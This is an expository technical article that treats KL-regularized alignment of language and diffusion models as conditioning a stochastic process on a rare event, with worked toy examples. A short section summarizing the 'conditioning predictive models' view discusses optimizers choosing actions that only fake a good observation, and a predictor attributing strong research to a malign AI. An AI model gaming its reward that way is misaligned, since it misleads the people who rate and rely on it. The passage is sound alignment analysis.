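# KL-regularized alignment as conditioning a stochastic process on a rare event

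## Tilted distributions and conditioned processes

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and a diffusion model turns random noise into an image, a protein, or a sound. Developers usually build either kind in two stages. They first fit the model to a large body of data, then adjust it so that its outputs score higher on some measure of quality, such as a rating learned from human preferences, a check that a mathematical answer is right, or the predicted activity of a DNA sequence. This measure is called the reward, written $r$, and the adjustment is called alignment. The model before the adjustment is called the reference model, written $\pi_0$.

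Maximizing the reward alone tends to work badly because a reward function is an imperfect measure of what people want, and the highest-scoring outputs are often degenerate. So the usual task is to raise the reward while staying close to the reference model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for training on human preferences and training on checkable answers, with only the source of the reward changed. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, start from that formula for diffusion models.

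The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution, which reweights the reference model's outputs by an exponential of their reward. Probability theorists have long used nearly the same reweighting to describe a random process given that a rare event occurs. Treating generation as a random process makes the connection easier to see.

### Text and images as random processes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the sampler draws one at random, and the drawn token joins the text that the network reads for the next draw. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the step probabilities:

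$$\pi_0(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. (Everything also depends on the prompt, which stays fixed and which the notation leaves out.) Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that this is a Markov chain, meaning a process whose next state depends only on its present state, once one takes the state to be the whole window of recent tokens that the network can read. Generating text is then simulating that chain from the prompt onwards. The same paper puts the number of possible hundred-token texts at roughly $10^{470}$, so nobody can list them with their probabilities. One can only walk through the chain a step at a time.

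A diffusion model runs a different chain. During training, a program adds a little Gaussian noise to a real image, again and again, perhaps a thousand times, until nothing recognizable remains, and a network learns to undo one step of the damage. To make a new image the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the learned steps in reverse. The state is now a list of pixel values, about three million of them for a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. With very small steps the chain approaches a stochastic differential equation,

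$$dX_t = b(X_t, t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

in which the drift $b$ is the average direction of movement, $dW_t$ is a small random kick, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the kicks. Time here runs from noise to image.

A toy language model illustrates all the constructions numerically. It writes exactly three tokens, each independently B with probability 0.1 or A with probability 0.9. The event $E$ is that the output has at least two Bs. Three outputs have exactly two Bs, each with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.009$, and BBB has probability 0.001. So $E$ has probability 0.028 under the reference model, or about one output in 36.

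### The objective and its optimum

"Close" needs a measure. The standard choice is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if $\pi$ can produce an output to which $\pi_0$ gives probability zero. An aligned model with a finite penalty can therefore produce only outputs that the reference model could also produce, though it can make unlikely ones common.

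The KL-regularized objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the trained model can move from the reference to increase reward. Conventions differ between papers, which can mislead readers who compare them. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, multiply the reward by $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, call that multiplier $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas means a weak penalty.

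Finding the best $\pi$ takes no calculus. Define the tilted distribution, which is the reference distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalized:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

The constant $Z$ is the partition function. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log Z + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$. Put that into the objective and the $\pi_0$ terms cancel:

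$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the tilted distribution is the unique optimum, and the maximum value of the objective is $\beta \log Z$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses the same identity to interpret KL-regularized RL as Bayesian inference with the reference model as the prior.

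The argument requires $Z$ to be finite, a condition Moitra and colleagues state explicitly in their result. A bounded reward guarantees this, but if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

In the toy model, let the reward be 1 on $E$ and 0 elsewhere. Tilting multiplies the weight of every output in $E$ by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the rest alone. At $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is $e^5 \approx 148.4$, so

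$$Z = 0.972 + 0.028 \times 148.4 \approx 5.13, \qquad \pi^*(E) = \frac{0.028 \times 148.4}{5.13} \approx 0.81.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$ and the event's probability rises to 0.998, compared with only 0.073 at $\beta = 1$.

Conditioning on $E$ removes every output outside the event and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by $1/0.028$. Each remaining output's log-ratio is then exactly $\log(1/0.028)$, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is $\log(1/0.028) \approx 3.58$ nats. More generally, conditioning on an event of probability $p$ gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$, the smallest possible for any distribution that makes the event certain. A model that always writes BBB also satisfies $E$ every time, but its KL divergence is $3 \log 10 \approx 6.91$ nats.

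| Distribution | Probability of $E$ | Probability that the first token is B | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Tilted, $\beta = 1$ | 0.073 | 0.127 | 0.03 |
| Tilted, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.810 | 0.566 | 2.42 |
| Tilted, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.998 | 0.678 | 3.56 |
| Conditioned on $E$ | 1 | 0.679 | 3.58 |

For this reward, the tilted distributions approach the conditioned one as $\beta$ shrinks, but at any fixed $\beta$ they differ and have different objective values. At $\beta = 0.2$, the reference model scores 0.028 and the conditioned distribution scores $1 - 0.2 \times 3.58 \approx 0.285$. The tilted distribution scores higher, at $\beta \log Z \approx 0.327$, because its expected reward is 19% lower than the conditioned distribution's but its divergence from the reference model is more than a nat smaller.

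Balasundaram and Rameshwar study a variant in which the designer caps the KL divergence and maximizes expected reward under the cap. The solution is again a tilted distribution, with the tilt just strong enough for the divergence to reach the cap. In the toy model, a cap of 2.42 nats gives the row for $\beta = 0.2$.

Developers cannot compute the tilted distribution directly for real texts, because the sum that defines $Z$ runs over all possible outputs, too many to enumerate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore separates the objective from the algorithms that approximate its optimum, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), a training method that raises the probability of sampled responses that scored well. These algorithms would reach the tilted distribution if they worked perfectly.

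### The h-function and the h-transform

The formula for $\pi^*$ assigns weights to finished outputs, but a language model has to sample its first token before the output is finished. What distribution should that token come from so that the completed text follows the tilted or conditioned distribution?

Take conditioning first. For a partial output $y_{<t}$, let $h(y_{<t})$ be the probability under the reference model that the finished output will land in $E$. Bayes' rule gives the conditioned probability that the next token is $v$:

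$$\pi_0(v \mid y_{<t}, E) = \frac{\pi_0(v \mid y_{<t})\, \Pr(E \mid y_{<t} v)}{\Pr(E \mid y_{<t})} = \pi_0(v \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{h(y_{<t} v)}{h(y_{<t})}.$$

The new step probability is the old one times $h(\text{next})/h(\text{now})$. This reweighting is called Doob's h-transform. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves it for language models with the same two-line argument, where the event is that the finished text obeys a given grammar. The formula requires $h(y_{<t}) > 0$ because the conditional distribution is undefined once a partial output can no longer reach the event.

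In the toy model, after a first B the event needs at least one more B in two tries, so $h(\text{B}) = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. After a first A it needs two Bs in a row, so $h(\text{A}) = 0.01$. Before anything is on the page, $h$ is 0.028. The conditioned chance of opening with B is therefore

$$0.1 \times \frac{0.19}{0.028} \approx 0.679.$$

If the first token is B, the chance of B at the second step is $0.1 \times 1/0.19 \approx 0.526$. If the first token is A, it is $0.1 \times 0.1/0.01 = 1$, because a second A would make two Bs impossible. At the third step, an output that already has two Bs goes back to the reference probabilities, 0.1 for B and 0.9 for A, because the event has happened and $h$ is 1 whichever token comes next. If it has only one B, the third token must be B. The reference model's tokens are independent of one another, but in the conditioned process each token's distribution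 depends on the earlier tokens, and only through $h$.

The tilted distribution works in the same way, with a broader definition. The h-function is the expected final weight given the partial output so far:

$$h(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right],$$

where the indicator of an event can replace the exponential and give back the conditioned case. To derive the step rule, add up $\pi^*$ over all completions of a partial output. The result is $\pi_0(y_{\le t})\,h(y_{\le t})/Z$. Dividing this by the same expression one token earlier leaves

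$$\pi^*(v \mid y_{<t}) = \pi_0(v \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{h(y_{<t} v)}{h(y_{<t})}.$$

The new probabilities sum to one because $h$ at the current state is the average of $h$ at the next state under the reference model. When a sampler applies the rule at every step, the intermediate values of $h$ cancel, so the probability of a finished output $y$ is its reference probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, as the tilted distribution requires. At $\beta = 0.2$ the toy model has $h(\text{B}) \approx 29.0$, $h(\text{A}) \approx 2.47$ and $h = Z \approx 5.13$ at the start, so the first token is B with probability $0.1 \times 29.0/5.13 \approx 0.566$.

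The derivation doesn't require generating tokens from left to right. *D-DOIT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rule for masked diffusion models, which fill in tokens at scattered positions. These models always start from a fully blank sequence, where $h$ equals $Z$.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar assign a reward $r$ to each pair of adjacent tokens, so reward accrues along the sequence. Each step's probability is then multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ as well as by the ratio of $h$ values. The function $h$ now includes only the reward still to come, and they compute it backwards from the last token, where it is 1.

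Several fields discovered this function independently and gave it different names. Reinforcement learning usually works with its logarithm. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives the optimal value function at a prompt as $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is $\beta \log h$ before the first token. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train "twist functions" to score partial texts, and the optimal twist at each length is $h$ up to a constant factor. Physical chemists use the committor, the probability that a molecule in a given shape will reach a product state before it returns to the reactant state. In *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, Du, He and colleagues (2026) identify the committor with the h-function of a process conditioned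 to complete the reaction.

### The diffusion version

For an image model the steps are small Gaussian moves, and multiplying by a ratio of $h$ values turns into adding a push. Over a short time $\delta$, the reference process moves from $x$ to a Gaussian point $x'$ with mean $x + b\,\delta$ and covariance $\sigma\sigma^\top \delta$. For such a small move, the part of the ratio $h(x', t+\delta)/h(x,t)$ that depends on $x'$ is close to $\exp\big(\nabla \log h \cdot (x' - x)\big)$, the exponential of a linear function. Multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean by the covariance times the slope and leaves its spread alone. The new mean is $x + (b + \sigma\sigma^\top \nabla \log h)\,\delta$, so the transformed process is

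$$dX_t = \left[b(X_t,t) + \sigma\sigma^\top \nabla \log h(X_t, t)\right]dt + \sigma\,dW_t.$$

The tutorial *Doob’s h-Transform and Conditional Markov Chains* (2026) derives this more carefully and works through a standard case. Take Brownian motion, which has no drift and unit noise, and condition it to be at the point $z$ at time $T$. The extra drift is $(z - x)/(T - t)$, which pulls the process towards $z$ more strongly as $t$ approaches $T$. A soft reward can produce a much gentler drift. If the reward is the final position, $r(x) = x$, then the extra drift $\nabla \log h$ is the constant $1/\beta$.

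The full transform also reweights the initial state by $h(\text{start})/Z$. This factor is 1 when generation starts from a fixed prompt or a blank sequence. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so correcting the drift alone produces the tilted distribution only if the starting noise is independent of the final image. Dandapanthula and Boffi ensure this independence with a particular schedule of noise levels.

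### Optimal control and guidance

The h-transform also supplies the optimal control, which is the smallest change to each step, measured by KL divergence, that makes the process follow the tilted law. The KL divergence between two processes is a sum over steps. Each step contributes the divergence between the new and old next-token distributions, averaged over the partial outputs that the new process visits. In the toy model, the conditioned process contributes 0.97 nats at the first token, 1.13 at the second and 1.48 at the third, which add up to the 3.58 nats found above.

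The conditioned process has the smallest total KL divergence, summed over all tokens. The last token contributes the most, because an output with just one B must then produce another, which adds $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. Forcing B at the first two positions would reduce the third token's divergence to zero, but the two forced tokens would add $2 \log 10 \approx 4.61$ nats. The total is smaller when the process lets B occur by chance and forces it only when necessary.

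For a diffusion with altered drift $b + \sigma u$, the KL cost of the control $u$ is half the expected integral of $|u|^2$ over time. The optimal control is $u^* = \sigma^\top \nabla \log h$, as Du and colleagues state for the committor. *Learning collective variables that respect permutational symmetry* (2025) describes the resulting drift as the smallest modification, in the squared-error sense, that sends every trajectory to its target. *Optimal control formulation of transition path problems for Markov Jump Processes* (2023) covers processes that jump between separate states, where the cost is again a KL divergence, also called relative entropy.

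In practice, no one can compute $\nabla \log h$ exactly for an image model, because that would mean averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the images the model might still produce from the current noisy state. Developers use estimates instead. Any correction they add to a diffusion model's generation steps to steer it toward high reward is called guidance. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, condition on the finished sample's reward exceeding a threshold. They simulate a batch of completions from the current state, use them to estimate $h$ and its gradient, divide the gradient by $h$, and add the result to the network's denoising direction. When the states are tokens, there is no gradient to add, so Wu and colleagues reweight the probabilities of candidate next states.

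### Estimating a small probability

Suppose an engineer can sample from the toy model but does not know that $E$ has probability 0.028. The obvious way to estimate this probability is to draw many outputs and count how often $E$ occurs, which *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) calls direct Monte Carlo. The relative error is the estimator's standard deviation divided by the quantity it estimates. For $n$ samples and an event of probability $p$, this is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. A thousand samples from the toy model give a relative error of about 19%. For an event with probability one in a million, a relative error of 10% takes about a hundred million samples.

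The alternative is to sample from another distribution, called the proposal, that produces the event more often, and then correct for the difference by weighting each output. An output's importance weight is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose the proposal writes A and B with equal probability, so that half of its outputs fall in $E$. An output with exactly two Bs has weight $0.009/0.125 = 0.072$, and BBB has weight $0.001/0.125 = 0.008$. The average weight over all samples, counting outputs outside $E$ as zero, is 0.028 in expectation, and a thousand samples now reduce the relative error to about 4%.

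The conditioned distribution itself is a perfect proposal. If the engineer samples from it, every output has weight exactly 0.028, so a single sample gives the exact answer. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that when the proposal equals the tilted distribution, the weights computed from the unnormalized target $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$ all equal $Z$ and so have zero variance. But building this proposal requires the h-function, whose value before the first token is the number the engineer is trying to estimate.

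## The view that KL-regularized alignment is conditioning

People who hold this view start from the fact that a pretrained model is a probability distribution over texts, fitted to an enormous amount of human writing. They take alignment to mean updating that distribution on evidence about what people want. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. If they are right, the KL penalty helps define the target, and a developer who treats it as a limit on reward maximization has misunderstood the objective.

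### Control as inference

The idea grew out of control theory, which studies how to steer a system at the lowest cost. *Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control* (2021) traces it to Kalman, who saw that the equations for estimating the state of a linear system with Gaussian noise have the same structure as the equations for steering it. For other systems, the usual tool is the Bellman equation, which gives the lowest cost from the present state in terms of the lowest costs from the possible next states. It contains a minimum over actions, which makes it hard to solve when there are many states.

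Kappen in 2005 and Todorov between 2007 and 2009 each found a class of problems in which the minimum disappears. Todorov let the controller choose the transition probabilities directly, at a cost equal to their KL divergence from the system's passive behaviour. Write $q(x' \mid x)$ for the passive probabilities, $R(x)$ for the cost of being in state $x$, and $h(x)$ for the exponential of minus the lowest future cost. Then

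$$h(x) = e^{-R(x)} \sum_{x'} q(x' \mid x)\, h(x').$$

This equation is linear in $h$, and statisticians use the same recursion to pass evidence backwards along a chain of random variables. When only the final state has a cost, $h$ at each step is the average of $h$ one step later under the passive dynamics, so Todorov's function is the h-function of the previous section.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) did the same for whole trajectories in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*. Their cost for a trajectory distribution $p$ is $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ plus the expected sum of the state costs. If the passive process $q$ is the reference model and the summed state cost is $-r/\beta$, the total cost equals $-J/\beta$, so the tilted distribution minimizes it.

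Kappen and colleagues give an example with no state costs. Four blocks stand in a tower at one of four positions around a ring, and the controller has eight moves to rebuild the tower at the opposite position. They fix the first and last states and compute the probability of each move given both, which is just conditioning. The first block is equally likely to move left or right because the ring is symmetric. The most probable moves spread the blocks out until each position holds one, then gather them at the goal.

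*Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) points out that such closed-form solutions exist only for a restricted class of control problems. Text generation fits this class well because the model sets the probability of every token and nothing else affects how the text continues.

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly know the idea from a tutorial by Levine (2018). *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* adds a binary variable to each time step. The variable is 1 if the step was "optimal", which has probability $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward for that step's state and action. Conditioning on a 1 at every step multiplies each trajectory's prior probability by the exponential of its total reward. The best policy then comes from "backward messages", which are again the h-function and give the probability that all remaining steps will be optimal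 given the current state. The match with standard planning is exact when each action determines the next state, as choosing a token does, but random environments complicate it.

Levine admits that setting the probability to $e^r$ can look peculiar and arbitrary at first. It also requires $r \le 0$, since a probability cannot exceed one. The claim that alignment is conditioning on an event depends on answering both points.

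### Alignment as Bayesian inference

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley applied the idea to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They start with maximizing expected reward alone. If one text has the highest reward, the optimal model always writes that text. If several texts tie for the highest reward, any model that writes only those texts is optimal, however it divides probability among them. In the three-token example, a model that always writes BBB gets the full expected reward of 1, and so does the reference model conditioned on at least two Bs.

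Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from the better-known problems of insufficient exploration, where training never finds the good texts, and reward misspecification, where the reward scores the wrong texts highly. Collapse would still happen with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. They argue that even if one text were the best, nobody would want a language model that could produce only that text. Researchers had already seen fluency and diversity fall under reward maximization in tasks including translation, summarization, story generation and code generation.

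On their account, adding the KL penalty turns training into an inference problem. As in Levine's construction, let $r \le 0$, and let $O$ be the statement that an output is optimal, which has probability $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ given the output $y$. Averaging this probability over the reference model's outputs gives $\Pr(O) = Z$. By the earlier identity $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, the quantity $J(\pi)/\beta$ is therefore never above $\log \Pr(O)$, and statisticians call it the evidence lower bound. Raising this bound by adjusting a convenient distribution, here a neural network, is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that one cannot compute. So a developer who trains with a KL penalty is doing approximate Bayesian inference.

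They value this view most for separating modelling from inference. Modelling means choosing the target distribution, and exponentiating a reward is one of several ways to do it. If a dialogue system must never curse, the natural target keeps the reference probabilities of all texts without curses, sets the rest to zero and renormalizes. Conditioning produces this target exactly, which no finite reward can do. Inference means getting samples from the target. Fine-tuning does this by changing the network's weights, while filtering draws samples from the reference model and discards unacceptable ones. An aligned model can therefore fail because the developer chose the wrong target or because training did not reach it, and the two failures need different repairs.

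*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* takes the separation further by keeping the same tilted target but changing the inference. The method draws outputs from the reference model, weights each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and fits the network to the weighted data by ordinary supervised training. In matched-budget experiments on Qwen3 models, it did about as well as standard baselines.

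Korbak, Perez and Buckley then ask which ingredient explains the success of KL-regularized training. Reward maximization degenerates without the divergence term. Their example of divergence minimization without reinforcement learning is Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, and gets results comparable to KL-regularized training. They conclude that the divergence explains the success, and suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for aligning language models. The argument is good, but it compares results from separate lines of work rather than from a single controlled experiment.

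They also list what the view had yet to explain. Other researchers had found that expected reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Tilting reproduces this in one simple case. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with variance $s^2$, tilting raises the expected reward by $s^2/\beta$ at a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This helps explain the finding if the partly trained models are close to tilted distributions, which the formula cannot show. The view also offers little help with choosing training settings such as $\beta$.

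Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), applies conditioning more literally, during pretraining. The network learns to imitate text given a score for how well that text matches human preferences, so a user can later condition on a good score. Of the objectives Korbak compared for pretraining with feedback, this simple one gave the best alignment and the most robustness to adversarial prompts. Using feedback from the start also tended to work better than adding it only at fine-tuning. These results support conditioning as a training method, but they don't show whether models trained in the ordinary way end up at a posterior.

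### Why condition a predictor?

A further argument starts from the hypothesis in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) that a large pretrained model is a predictor of the world. Its training data reach it through a sort of camera: events happen, people write about some of them, and someone collects and filters the text. To predict that text well, the model needs some representation of the hidden events behind it. A prompt then works as an observation. The model infers which states of the world would have produced the prompt and predicts what else one would see in them.

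Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning with a KL penalty as another way to get a conditional distribution from the pretrained one. They think conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a pretrained model, for two reasons. First, prediction is a simple objective, so they think training is more likely to produce a system that pursues it than one that pursues a different objective but behaves similarly in training. Second, a developer can steer a predictor by choosing what it predicts, ideally the work of careful people.

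Directly optimizing over predictions is more dangerous than conditioning. Suppose a planner always picks the action after which the model predicts the largest number of happy people on camera. It could easily choose an action that only makes people look happy, because the score depends on the picture. Conditioning shares part of this weakness, because developers can condition on observations, such as "the camera shows a diamond", but not on the diamond being there. A reward learned from human ratings has the same limitation. A high reward is evidence that a rater would approve of the text, but the rater might approve for reasons other than its being true.

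How a model explains an observation also depends on the information it already has. In one of their examples, the observation is that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger may infer that he wanted to go home to family, while a model with data showing that he grew up there may infer an earthquake. The worrying case is a very good piece of research for which the model's best explanation is that a malign AI wrote it. Much of their paper is about choosing conditionals that avoid this.

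For someone who accepts the predictor picture, staying at an exact posterior has a further benefit: the tilted model is still the original predictor, updated on one known piece of evidence, so a developer can ask what that evidence implies. The developer can't do this with a network that has moved away from every posterior. Hubinger and colleagues are themselves unsure whether the predictor picture is the best one for models trained on human feedback.

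### The acceptance event

Everything so far uses Bayes' rule with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of a likelihood. Literal conditioning requires an event that can occur while the reference model runs. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that, in general, Bayes' rule reduces conditioning on an observation to specifying how probable the observation is given each possible state. Here the states are finished outputs.

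Suppose that the reward never exceeds $r_{\max}$. Draw an output $y$ from the reference model and then accept it with probability

$$a(y) = \exp\left(\frac{r(y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

This lies between 0 and 1, so a random number generator can carry it out. The overall probability of acceptance and the distribution of accepted outputs are

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[a(y)] = Z e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}, \qquad \Pr(y \mid \text{accept}) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, a(y)}{\Pr(\text{accept})} = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

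The second expression is exactly the tilted distribution for any $\beta$. Subtracting $r_{\max}$ also removes the restriction to negative rewards, because a constant shift in the reward cancels against $Z$.

In the three-token example $r_{\max} = 1$. At $\beta = 0.2$ the sampler accepts every output with at least two Bs and accepts any other output with probability $e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$. The overall acceptance probability is $0.028 + 0.972 \times 0.0067 \approx 0.0345$, or about one draw in 29. Of the accepted outputs, $0.028/0.0345$ or 81% have at least two Bs, which matches the tilted distribution. The overall acceptance probability is 0.386 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.02804 at $\beta = 0.1$. The second value is almost the probability of $E$, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the sampler rejects nearly everything outside $E$.

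The same construction works token by token. Given a partial output, the probability of eventual acceptance is the h-function times $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$. This constant factor cancels in the ratio of the next acceptance probability to the current one, leaving $h(\text{next})/h(\text{now})$, so conditioning on acceptance and tilting by the reward give the same next-token probabilities.

Sometimes the acceptance event has an everyday meaning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley take the reward to be the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the acceptance probability is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and the tilted model is the reference model conditioned on its output being inoffensive. If this is the probability that a randomly chosen reader would find the text inoffensive, then $\beta = 1/2$ squares it, giving the probability that two independent readers would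 both find it inoffensive. Smaller values of $\beta$ correspond to requiring more readers to agree. When the reward is on an arbitrary scale, the acceptance event has no such interpretation and is only a mathematical device.

The device also affects how one measures rarity. Conditioning on an event of probability 0.0345 gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.0345) \approx 3.37$ nats, but the tilted distribution at $\beta = 0.2$ is only 2.42 nats from the reference model. The first figure is larger because it covers the random acceptance decision as well as the output. Among accepted outputs, 19% had only a 0.0067 chance of acceptance, which accounts for the other $0.19 \times 5 \approx 0.95$ nats. Raising the ceiling from $r_{\max}$ to 1.2 would multiply the acceptance probability by $e^{-1}$ without changing the distribution of accepted outputs. So a tilted distribution does not determine a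 single acceptance probability, although a ceiling of $r_{\max}$ gives the highest one.

KL-regularized alignment is equivalent to conditioning on an event of positive probability only if the reward is bounded above on the outputs that the reference model can produce. Conditioning on an event of probability $p$ can multiply an output's probability by at most $1/p$, whereas the tilt from a reward with no upper bound multiplies some probabilities by arbitrarily large factors. For example, if the reference is a standard normal and $r(x) = x$, then $Z$ is finite and the tilted distribution is a normal centred on $1/\beta$, but the ratio of the tilted density to the reference density grows without limit as $x$ increases.

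### A high average over many samples

The normal example does have a conditioning interpretation if one conditions a large batch of samples together. This is the Gibbs conditioning principle from statistical mechanics. The exponential is not an arbitrary choice here, because it can be derived from a hard threshold on the reward.

Suppose we draw $n$ outputs independently from the reference model and their average reward is at least $a$, which is higher than the model's expected reward. To see what a typical one of these outputs looks like, consider the batch's composition, the fraction of the $n$ samples that equal each possible output. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of a composition close to a distribution $Q$ shrinks roughly as $\exp(-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi_0))$. Many compositions have an average reward of at least $a$, but those close to the one with the smallest KL divergence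 are exponentially more likely than the rest, so for large $n$ they have nearly all the conditional probability.

That composition minimizes the KL divergence from the reference model subject to an expected reward of at least $a$. It is a tilted distribution, with $\beta$ set so that the expected reward is exactly $a$. Because the samples are interchangeable, each one follows this distribution in the limit.

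Csiszár (1984) proved a general version in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem*. The theorem covers any constraint that defines a convex set of compositions, under regularity conditions, and the convergence holds in KL divergence. Csiszár also showed that the conditioned samples behave almost like independent draws from the limiting distribution. For finite sets of outputs, *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszár, Cover and Choi, 1987) states that the joint distribution of any fixed number of the samples approaches that of independent draws from the tilt as $n$ grows.

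Take a reward that is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and require an average of at least 0.5. Tilting turns the odds of a reward of 1 from 1 to 9 into $e^{1/\beta}$ to 9. They need to be even, so $e^{1/\beta} = 9$, which means $1/\beta = \log 9 \approx 2.197$ and $\beta \approx 0.455$. The KL divergence of the tilt from the reference is

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} = \log\frac{5}{3} \approx 0.511,$$

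so the probability of the event falls as $\exp(-0.511\,n)$, up to factors that change more slowly.

Ten samples already come close to the limit. The exact probability that at least five of them have reward 1 is 0.0016. Given this event, any particular sample has reward 1 with probability 0.51. The samples are still slightly dependent. If the first has reward 1, the probability for the second drops to 0.46, because only four or more of the other nine then need to have reward 1. This dependence fades as $n$ grows.

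In the three-token example, conditioning on an average reward of 0.81 over a large batch of $n$ outputs gives the tilted distribution with $\beta = 0.2$. The probability of this event falls as $\exp(-2.42\,n)$, where 2.42 is the KL divergence in the earlier table. Conditioning on the acceptance event gives the same distribution from a single output, with probability 0.0345. Both are valid descriptions of the aligned model as the reference model conditioned on an unlikely event, but the two events have different probabilities.

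The principle requires the reward to have exponential moments, meaning that $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]$ is finite for at least some $\beta$. Heavy-tailed rewards can violate this condition. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) notes that a single sample may then account for the whole excess while the others stay unchanged.

A batch of unrelated outputs is still some way from a single piece of text. Csiszár and colleagues close part of the distance by conditioning one long Markov chain on a high average of a function of adjacent states. Under conditions that keep the chain from splitting into separate parts, the conditioned process approaches another Markov chain. Write $W(y \mid x)$ for the original transition probabilities and $r(x, y)$ for the reward of moving from $x$ to $y$. Then the new probabilities are

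$$W^*(y \mid x) = W(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \frac{v(y)}{\lambda\, v(x)},$$

where $\lambda$ and $v$ are the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $W(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and its right eigenvector. This is an h-transform with $v$ as the h-function. Balasundaram and Rameshwar reach the same matrix from the alignment side: the step probabilities of their tilted Markov model settle to these values everywhere except near the end of the text.

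### Best-of-n as approximate conditioning

In best-of-$n$ sampling, developers draw $n$ outputs from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward. This is related to waiting for a large batch to have a high average reward, though nobody generates text by waiting for such a batch. Best-of-$n$ sampling needs no training, and in practice its trade-off between reward and KL divergence is often as good as that of much more elaborate methods.

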